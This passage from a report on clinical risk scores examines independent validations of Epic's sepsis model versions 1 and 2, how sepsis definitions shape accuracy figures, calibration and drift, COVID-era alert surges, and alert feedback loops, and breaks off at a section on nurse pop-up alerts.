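Tuning probably couldn't have improved the AUROC either. Dutta and colleagues describe version 1 as having fixed weights, so a hospital could change who received alerts and at what score, but not how the model ranked patients.

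Epic has a fairer point about the 183 septic patients whom the ESM flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, about four a week over the study period. But staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each one, and the study can't show how many would have received antibiotics sooner because of an alert.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as sepsis. To build version 1, Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected to both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, and a model built this way is trained to predict when doctors recognize sepsis, though they miss some cases altogether. The Michigan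 team counted a case as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis billing code and the records also showed SIRS signs and organ dysfunction.

Singh added that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. That seems right, because others have reproduced its numbers. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure was accurate for predicting which patients would eventually get a billing code for sepsis, but that prediction is of little use to a nurse.

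### Predictions made after doctors had acted

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, which made the timing problem worse. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 9:00, the patient's ESM score rises at 9:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 10:00. A validation study that uses every score before 10:00 counts this as a successful prediction, although the score rose because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

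Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each hospitalization, they identified the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The team then found each patient's highest Epic Sepsis Model score up to each of three points in time.

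| Scores included | AUROC | PPV at a threshold of 6 | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first of these orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it does not measure early warning. The 0.62 in the second row agrees with the earlier Michigan result of 0.63, but the two studies used the same hospital and overlapping years, so the agreement adds little independent confirmation. The model did no better than guessing before doctors had ordered anything.

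The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has more than one cause. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, so they had few scores, and counting only those before the first order left even fewer. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave many of them far more chances to reach a high score. This probably explains why the AUROC could fall slightly below 0.5.

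Kamran and colleagues checked for this by building a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Because this model didn't use orders, its loss of 0.09 suggests that roughly three-fifths of the ESM's loss of 0.15 came from having only early, sparse data. The rest is consistent with the ESM relying on what doctors had already done. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) presents that reliance as the main finding, but the comparison supports a more modest claim.

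The AUROC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.53 when the team removed only the scores that followed a blood culture order, but stayed at 0.61 when they removed only those that followed an order for fluids. Doctors usually order cultures because they suspect an infection, and they give fluids for many reasons, so this pattern fits the idea that the model's scores reflected doctors' suspicion.

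Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. A model with poor early accuracy could still help if its alerts made staff act faster on patients they already suspected of having sepsis. Epic's claim doesn't contradict the figures in the table, and testing it would require outcome studies.

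### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared, and released it to customers in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Version 2 replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, which use 66 inputs chosen from 900 candidates, and it predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes. Epic said Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model. The definition was published after Epic collected the data for that model, but two years before it released version 1.

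The other big change lets a hospital refit the model to its own patients. At Mass General Brigham, for example, Epic set the model's structure and inputs, and Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 of the health system's patient encounters. The inputs still include medicines that staff have given, so the redesigned model could have the same timing problem.

The largest independent test is a study of four health systems led by Andrew Wong, who also led the 2021 validation that criticized version 1. The team collected 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis, immediately after each system switched to its own tuned version 2. They compared the sites at whatever threshold gave 60% sensitivity.

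| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
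| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per case, 4-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon Health & Science University, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Epic's reported AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 falls within the range that independent researchers found. For version 1, Epic's reported range was well above Michigan's result.

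The thresholds varied most across the four sites. Epic's recommended starting threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three, so local tuning evidently doesn't make a score of 25 equivalent at every hospital.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding infections that patients bring from home than those they catch in hospital. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, where cases were more complicated and sepsis tended to begin later. The four systems also included very different sets of patients. The median encounter lasted roughly a day at Michigan and Oregon but about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where many patients went home the same day and were easy to tell apart from septic ones.

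The results from Mass General Brigham support the same conclusion. With an eight-hour horizon and the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for scores computed in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital choosing a warning score for ward patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.82 than to the headline figures.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in a patient's first hour until a complete blood count is available, because the early scores are too erratic. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and had no blood count. These made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the true sensitivity was lower than 60%. At Michigan, the threshold of 14 caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of the total. Many of the excluded patients were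 probably visibly ill on arrival, and no model could have given much warning, but hospitals won't get an alert for every septic patient.

### How much better is version 2?

At all four sites, version 1 kept running silently while version 2 sent the alerts, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. At 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7–14%, compared with 13–26% for version 2. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold.

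The comparison gives version 2 an advantage because the researchers judged both models by Sepsis-3, which only version 2 was built to predict. Local tuning must also have helped, but version 2 reached an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts without it, so even the untuned model is probably an improvement. The study can't separate the effects of the new method, the new definition and the tuning, but a hospital that upgrades gets all three.

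In August 2025, when Epic last gave figures, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. Epic told TechTarget in 2026 that the critical studies had mostly tested its first-generation models, and that its current model had passed an independent validation in four health systems. This is a reasonable defence of version 2, but it doesn't help the hospitals that still run the model those studies tested.

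### Does version 2 warn staff before they suspect sepsis?

Wong and colleagues also ran a test much like Kamran's. They moved the event time to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture whenever that order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. At Michigan, where Kamran and colleagues had tested version 1, it fell from 0.82 to 0.80. For the cases the model caught, the median warning time before the first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

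The most important improvement in version 2 is that it can identify patients before doctors order anything, which version 1 couldn't do at Michigan. But the first order only approximates when a doctor begins to suspect sepsis. Yang and colleagues point out that unrecorded suspicion can still affect the model's inputs. For instance, a worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure every half hour, long before anyone orders a culture.

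Dutta and colleagues report a similarly reassuring result from Mass General Brigham, but their evidence is weaker. Their AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they removed scores that came after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. However, they had already defined Sepsis-3 as starting at the first culture or antibiotic, so there was little left to remove.

When they removed scores after the first lactate test instead, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They write in their discussion that performance did not degrade significantly, which is hard to reconcile with this drop. Some of the drop may come from a change in the mix of patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes PPV across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, which suggests the remaining patients were sicker and therefore harder to rank. Repeating the analysis with the same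 patients before and after removing the scores would show whether the change in patients contributed to the drop.

### Alerts per case

Version 2 still produced many false alarms. Staff who responded to every high score would make between 24 assessments (Emory) and 69 (Michigan) for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Michigan's 69 is lower than version 1's 109, and version 2 achieved it at a threshold that detected far more cases, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

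The number of flagged patients is more useful for planning than the number of high scores, and the published results allow a rough estimate of it. Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 encounters a day. At the thresholds in the table, the model would flag about 51 patients a day at Michigan, 7 of them with sepsis, and about 13 at MetroHealth, 3 of them with sepsis. Michigan staff would have about four times as many patients to assess as MetroHealth staff, with the same software set to the same sensitivity.

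Alerts at all four sites were also most frequent immediately after admission and became rarer as the stay went on. This makes sense because new patients have the most unexplained symptoms, but it means that most of the work of responding to alerts falls on staff who are already assessing the patient.

Raising the threshold improves the PPV only up to a point. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached, so a hospital could not treat an alert as a probable diagnosis at any threshold. Kamran and colleagues mention that earlier work considered a PPV of 60% a good balance between alert fatigue and better decisions.

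### One model, three definitions of sepsis

The Michigan dispute began with two definitions of sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition matters. They ran version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024 and compared its scores with three definitions: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, the standard that Medicare uses to judge hospitals; and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use to track how common sepsis is. For each definition, they reported results at a threshold that balanced sensitivity against specificity.

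| Definition | What marks the start of sepsis | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | first culture or antibiotic | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 |
| SEP-1 | two or more SIRS signs with organ dysfunction | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 |

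Sepsis-3 produced more than twice as many cases as SEP-1 from the same patients. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, possibly because SEP-1 depends heavily on vital signs and blood tests that the model also uses. But its PPV was highest under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise either result as the model's best.

The AUROC varied by 0.09 with the definition of sepsis alone, about half the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures for version 1. Comparing an AUROC of 0.63 from one paper with 0.89 from another is therefore a poor measure of how much the model improved. The four-system study is better evidence because it applied one definition to both versions.

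A hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis before it chooses a threshold. If managers want to improve their Medicare quality scores, they should test the model against SEP-1, even though Epic trained it on Sepsis-3. They should also test it on the kind of patients it will monitor. Across all encounters at Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold for Sepsis-3 was 9, and 21% of encounters reached it. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. At that threshold, the model caught 69% of their sepsis cases with a PPV of 19.5%, but it flagged 15,419 of the 43,247 patients, or more than one in three.

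## How calibration changes between hospitals and over time

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was poorly calibrated in the University of Michigan's validation, meaning the risks it gave didn't match how often sepsis followed. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, and Michigan's Karandeep Singh explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that a score is the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. If that were accurate, at least 6 of every 100 scores above Michigan's threshold of 6 would precede sepsis within six hours. In the validation, about 1 in 109 did so within four hours. The extra two hours can't account for a difference that large, though Michigan's different definition of sepsis may explain part of it.

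Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A hospital can correct wrong probabilities with a short formula, but the formula does not raise a low AUROC.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest check is calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who deteriorated. A score that gives every patient a risk of 2% passes this check in a hospital where 2% deteriorate, although it cannot show which patients are at higher risk.

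Researchers also draw a calibration curve. They group readings by predicted risk, such as 0–5% and 5–10%, and plot the average prediction in each group against the share of readings followed by an event. If the score is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The curve is usually unreliable at high predicted risks because few patients have them. Among 20 patients with a predicted risk of 50%, anywhere from 6 to 14 events would be consistent with a well-calibrated score.

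The calibration slope reduces the curve to one number. Researchers fit a logistic regression whose only input is the original prediction:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

Here p is the original prediction, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The calibration slope is b and the intercept is a. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions need no correction. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when developers fit a model too closely to their own data. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. With a = −0.9 and b = 0.7, a predicted 40% becomes 23%, and a predicted 2% becomes 2.6%.

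Suppose a score predicts an average risk of 4% on a hospital's wards, but only 2% of patients deteriorate. The log-odds of 4% are −3.18 and those of 2% are −3.89, so the hospital can lower the log-odds of every prediction by about 0.71 (a = −0.71, b = 1).

| Original prediction | Log-odds | Log-odds after the shift | Corrected prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −3.89 | −4.60 | 1.0% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.91 | 5.2% |
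| 18.5% | −1.48 | −2.20 | 10% |
| 40% | −0.41 | −1.12 | 25% |

The exact shift would be slightly larger if the predictions varied widely, and statistical software finds the value that makes the averages match.

This correction keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUROC stays the same, but it changes the number of alerts at a fixed threshold. If a hospital alerts staff at a predicted risk of 10%, correcting the scores has the same effect on alerts as raising the threshold on the original scores to 18.5%. To keep the same alerts as before, the hospital has to lower its threshold to 5.2%. Correcting the scores does more than a threshold change only where staff see the predicted risks and act on them.

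A model's calibration can improve at new hospitals even as its ranking of patients gets worse. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, built models on 7,762 intensive care patients at one hospital to predict death after their first 48 hours. A model that used trends had an AUROC of 0.870 in later patients at the same hospital and 0.819 at 204 other hospitals. Its calibration slope was 1.28 at the home hospital and 1.15 elsewhere, where 1 is ideal, so its probabilities fitted the other hospitals better. If Pike's intercepts and slopes come from the same fit, a predicted 50% meant an actual risk of about 63% at home and 52% elsewhere.

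### Scores that are not probabilities

NEWS and the EDI don't give a probability, so there is no predicted risk to compare with the observed rate of events. A hospital can still count how often an event follows a given score, and the EDI results that Patel and colleagues collected suggest that this rate varies a great deal.

| Patients | EDI at or above | Followed by an event | Share of patients with an event |
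| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yale, ward patients | 41 | 6% | 4.6% |
| Yale, ward patients | 54 | 14% | 4.6% |
| San Diego, inpatients | 60 | 16% | 11.6% |
| Michigan, COVID-19 patients | 69 | 74% | 26.3% |

San Diego used a higher threshold than Yale and had more than twice the event rate, but a high score there was only slightly more likely to precede an event. The studies defined and counted events differently, so miscalibration does not explain all of this. One of the Michigan figures must also be wrong, because the sensitivity of 39% and specificity of 80% that Patel and colleagues list would give a PPV of about 41%, not 74%. Even 41% would be far above the PPVs in the other rows, probably because COVID-19 patients in early 2020 were much sicker than ordinary ward patients.

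Calibration also depends on how far ahead sepsis is counted. In the four-system study of version 2 of the sepsis model, where the thresholds for the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37, a high score was more likely to precede sepsis within four hours at Emory than at Oregon. When Wong and colleagues counted any sepsis later in the stay, the probability was higher at Oregon (26%) than at Emory (14%). Oregon's patients stayed much longer, which gave sepsis more time to develop.

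### Causes of drift

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI loses accuracy after launch, distinguishes three kinds of change in the data. X stands for a patient's measurements and Y for the outcome.

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of patients, P(X), changes, but patients with the same measurements have the same risk as before.
- **Label shift:** the event rate, P(Y), changes, but patients who have the event look the same as before, and so do those who don't.
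- **Concept shift:** the risk for given measurements, P(Y | X), changes.

An event rate can double for different reasons, and the right correction depends on the reason. If a hospital starts admitting older patients and the score accounts for age correctly, the score's predictions rise with the event rate and need no correction.

Guan and colleagues illustrate label shift with a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used at one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis are 2.25 times as high at the second hospital (0.25 / 0.111). If patients with sepsis look alike at both hospitals, and patients without sepsis do too, multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 2.25 corrects the model exactly. A predicted 10% becomes 20%, and a predicted 30% becomes 49%. This is the intercept update from the worked example, with a = 0.81.

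Concept shift is the hardest to correct because one input's relationship to the outcome may have changed while the others' have not. New treatments are a common cause. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, note that cholesterol-lowering statins worsened the calibration of models that predict heart disease.

Their letter also lists changes unrelated to patients' health. A newer troponin test, which measures heart damage, picks up much smaller amounts, so a detectable level is less alarming than it used to be. An update to the record system can redefine a variable. When insurers began to pay differently for sepsis than for other causes of death, hospitals recorded more sepsis. A new set of standard orders, or a change in when doctors place them, can also change the scores. Ward nurses would not notice any of these changes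 unless the alerts became obviously wrong.

How often staff take measurements can matter as much as the results. Pike added features to the mortality model for how often and when staff took each measurement. These features reduced the model's error in later patients at the home hospital but gave no clear benefit across the other 204 hospitals, improving predictions at only 48% of them. Pike then held the number of measurements constant and changed only their timing. The performance of models with the added features dropped most when the final 12 hours of readings were missing.

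That is a warning for scores such as CONCERN, whose inputs are mostly recording habits, and for any score that uses trends. In Pike's other, more encouraging result, the same features did help at the original hospital when the training data came from the many hospitals. Apparently a model must be trained on varied measuring habits before it can use them elsewhere.

The way a model is trained can also cause miscalibration. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, trained a model to predict death in intensive care on batches with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, a common way of handling rare events. Only 13.4% of the patients died, so in theory this raises every prediction by about 1.87 in log-odds, and a patient with an average risk would appear to have a 50% chance of dying. Uddin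 and colleagues state that the raw predictions overestimate risk and need recalibrating. The AUROC, which stayed between 0.878 and 0.900 in three test sets from 2008 to 2022, does not reveal this problem.

### One sepsis model at nine hospitals

The AUROC can change between hospitals too, and recalibration can't repair that. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues published a test of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at nine hospitals in one network. The test covered more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

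| Hospital | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but it falls to about −0.2 without hospitals A and B. Hospital E, with the third-highest sepsis rate, did better than hospital H. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than the summary makes, that the model nearly failed at two hospitals with high sepsis rates and did moderately at most of the others.

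Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, and that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for hospitals that buy a sepsis model because they have a lot of sepsis. Sepsis rates calculated from hospital records also depend on how often doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so some of the difference between hospitals may come from ordering practices.

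### Sepsis Watch moves from Duke to Ohio

Duke University's Sepsis Watch did much better in a new place. It is a neural network that reads a sequence of vital signs, blood tests and drugs. Duke trained it on records from October 2014 to December 2015 and has run it since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on stored records from Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The detailed results here come from their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, which covers 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. Sepsis developed within 36 hours in 3.4% of them.

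| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity when PPV is 20% | PPV when sensitivity is 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akron City Hospital | 0.919 | 76% | 24% |
| Barberton Hospital | 0.906 | 71% | 23% |
| Green (no hospital attached) | 0.960 | 27% | 16% |
| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 0.928 | 61% | 20% |

By then the model was five years old and was being applied in another state during the pandemic. It ranked patients well at all four sites. But at Green, which had the best AUROC, it caught only 27% of sepsis cases at a threshold where one alert in five was correct. Sepsis was probably rarer there, which lowers the PPV at any threshold.

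Valan and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each site, so their study can't show how Duke's own threshold would have worked in Ohio. They report how well the model ranks patients and its PPV, but not its calibration. Their workload estimates also conflict. At a PPV of 20%, the preprint gives both 7 and 29 alerts a day for Akron City. The hospital had about 166 visits a day, and if 3.4% of them involved sepsis, catching three-quarters of the cases at that PPV would take about 21 alerts a day, which is closer to the higher estimate.

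These results don't show that Sepsis Watch is a better model than Epic's. Sepsis Watch was tested on emergency patients, who are easy to rank because most go home, whereas the nine-hospital study covered inpatients. Valan and colleagues, many of whom work at Duke, also left out patients who had sepsis within an hour of arrival. Their study does show that a model can work at a new hospital without refitting, at least between emergency departments and with the same definition of sepsis.

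### Change over time

Drift at a single hospital is usually slow. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predict sudden kidney injury, followed over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration worsened, partly because the rate of kidney injury changed and partly because the same measurements came to indicate a different risk. In another study they cite, four models that predict death in hospital were tested on 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018. They stayed useful for more than a year after training, then gradually declined.

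The effects of gradual drift accumulate over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. In its worked example of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, and an alert threshold of 10%, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did on 2008–2010 patients.

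There is less evidence on ward deterioration scores. In the 2023–2024 test of eCARTv5, the AUROC barely changed but sensitivity fell, as would happen if the score's calibration had drifted but its ranking of patients had not. However, the test used live scores instead of recalculated ones, so drift may not be the cause.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

The pandemic caused a much more sudden change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts at four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, aligning the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

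| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Much of the rise from 9% to 21% happened because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed fairly healthy patients who rarely set off alerts. If all 953 alerting patients had stayed while the total number of patients fell to 6,634, the share with alerts would have risen to 14% with no extra alerts. The other 410 alerts a day added work for staff already under strain.

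Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the failure to dataset shift. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because fever was now often caused by the virus instead of bacteria.

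Their explanation is reasonable, but the 24-hospital study can't confirm it because it counted alerts without measuring their accuracy. More than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the extra alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. Even so, switching the alerts off was probably sensible, because they triggered a protocol built around antibiotics and fluids, which was the wrong response for many of these patients.

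### Alerts that change their own data

Slow drift and pandemics affect a model from outside, but using a model can also distort the data a hospital uses to judge it. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* summarizes a 2019 argument by Lenert and colleagues that prediction models therefore need surveillance, and that without it they will have limited effect and can become hazardous.

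If a score correctly predicts a 20% risk for each of 1,000 patients, about 200 of them would deteriorate without intervention. If alerts lead staff to prevent half of these events, the records show 100 events, or 10%, and the score seems to overpredict by a factor of two. An analyst corrects this by lowering all predictions by 0.81 in log-odds, so the next 1,000 patients like these get a predicted risk of 10%. If the alert threshold is 15%, no alert goes out, and 200 patients deteriorate. At the next update, the analyst finds that the score underpredicts and raises it again.

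Refitting the whole model does more damage than updating the intercept because it also changes how the model ranks patients. If staff respond well to patients with fast breathing, the new records contain many such patients who recovered, so the refitted model gives fast breathing a smaller weight. The AUROC then falls for the next group too.

Alerts can also distort treatment records. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes the launch of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that the model may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis. If a later version uses drugs as an input, its training data will include those treatments.

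Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the problem. They used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Belli (2023), in *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*. The models predicted death and sudden kidney injury. In one scenario the team retrained a model after hospitals had used it, in another they built a new model after a different one had been in use, and in the last they ran two models at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that acting on predictions could impair both the model itself and others. A hospital that installs a kidney alert may thus weaken its mortality score without touching it. Vaid calls this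 a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

These were simulations, so the size of the damage depends on how well the simulated staff respond to alerts. In the example above, if alerts prevented only a tenth of the events, the observed risk would be 18% instead of 20%, and few hospitals would notice. Feedback becomes a serious problem when alerts prevent a large share of events. An analyst who sees overprediction can't tell from the records alone whether the score is wrong or the alerts are preventing events.

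One response is to record who triggered an alert and what staff did next. Vaid, quoted by Mount Sinai, recommends that health systems start doing so promptly. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use causal inference to account for the preventive treatment. A hospital could also withhold alerts for a small random group of patients and update the score on them alone. That would give data unaffected by the alerts, but not warning staff about some patients is hard to defend unless there is real doubt that the alerts help.

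### Choosing a remedy

A hospital whose score has drifted can change the threshold, correct the predicted probabilities or refit the model. Larger changes need more data.

| Remedy | What it changes | Data it needs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New threshold | who triggers an alert | recent scores, plus outcomes to set it by sensitivity or PPV | leaves the displayed risks wrong |
| Intercept update | all risks, by the same amount in log-odds | about 100 events | miscorrects everyone if only one group of patients changed |
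| Intercept and slope update | the average risk and the spread of risks | several hundred events, some in high-risk patients | can't correct a single input that has changed its meaning |
| Refitting | the weight of every input | often thousands of events, with complete inputs | may fit chance patterns, and absorbs the effects of alerts |

The figure for the intercept follows from chance variation. When events are rare, the uncertainty in a is roughly ±2 / √(number of events). A hundred events give about ±0.2, so the true risk could be between 4% and 6% when the corrected risk is 5%. Observing a hundred events takes 5,000 patients at an event rate of 2%. Twenty-five events give ±0.4, which is enough to detect the shift of 0.71 in the worked example. The slope needs more data because a hundred events are often too few to distinguish a slope of 0.8 from one of 1.

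Moving the threshold is the quickest remedy. If a ward can handle 20 alerts a day, it can use last month's scores to choose a threshold that would have produced about that many, without waiting for outcomes. A hospital may be able to do little else with a proprietary model whose weights are fixed, such as version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Neither moving the threshold nor either kind of recalibration improves how well a model ranks patients by risk. At hospital A in the nine-hospital study, the AUROC was 0.54, so no threshold would have worked well.

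Refitting can improve the ranking of patients. When Pike removed measurements from the records, the features describing measurement habits lost their advantage, but retraining the model on the reduced records restored it. In the study of sepsis models from 2008 to 2019, a more complex method adapted the model using 1,500 recent patients, without their outcomes. It missed about as many cases as an ordinary model trained on data up to 2016, so the complexity seems to have helped little.

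Refitting can also cause what Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. A model that hospitals keep updating on recent patients can lose accuracy on rare conditions that the recent data hardly contain. Testing each new version on a fixed set of older cases would reveal this loss.

These remedies help only if someone notices the drift. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes checking each prediction against the outcome as it arrives, before using that patient's data to update the model. The approach is sound but slow at small hospitals. A hospital with 500 ward patients a month and an event rate of 2% would average 10 events a month, but chance alone would produce between about 4 and 16 in most months. It could easily take half a year or more to notice that a score overpredicts by a third.

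A hospital can detect a change sooner by monitoring the scores themselves, because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9–10% for months before the first COVID-19 case. An automatic warning at 12% would have gone off in the third week of the pandemic, perhaps a week before Michigan switched its alerts off. Staff would still have had to look at the patients to find out whether the model was wrong or the patients were sicker. Hospitals also could not have prepared a correction in advance. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of more than 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, points out that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change.

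## What staff do when an alert arrives

A hospital can send an alert to the bedside nurse as a pop-up in the patient's record, or page the rapid response team. It can also have remote nurses check each alert before anyone phones the ward, or send no message and only colour the patient's name on a list. These routes reach different people doing different work. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a study of the EDI at a 605-bed American hospital, describes doctors who move between units all day and read records on mobile devices, and nurses who mostly stay on one unit with a computer on wheels. A pop-up designed for the nurses' computers could easily miss the doctors.

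### Pop-ups for the bedside nurse

Duke University's hospitals added NEWS to their record system in 2015, with an automatic alert for nurses. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya, Clement and colleagues, 2019) compared 42,402 patients from a year before the launch with 42,920 from a year after it, at an academic and a community hospital. The system produced 175,357 alerts. If they all came in the year after the launch, that is about 480 a day, or four per patient.

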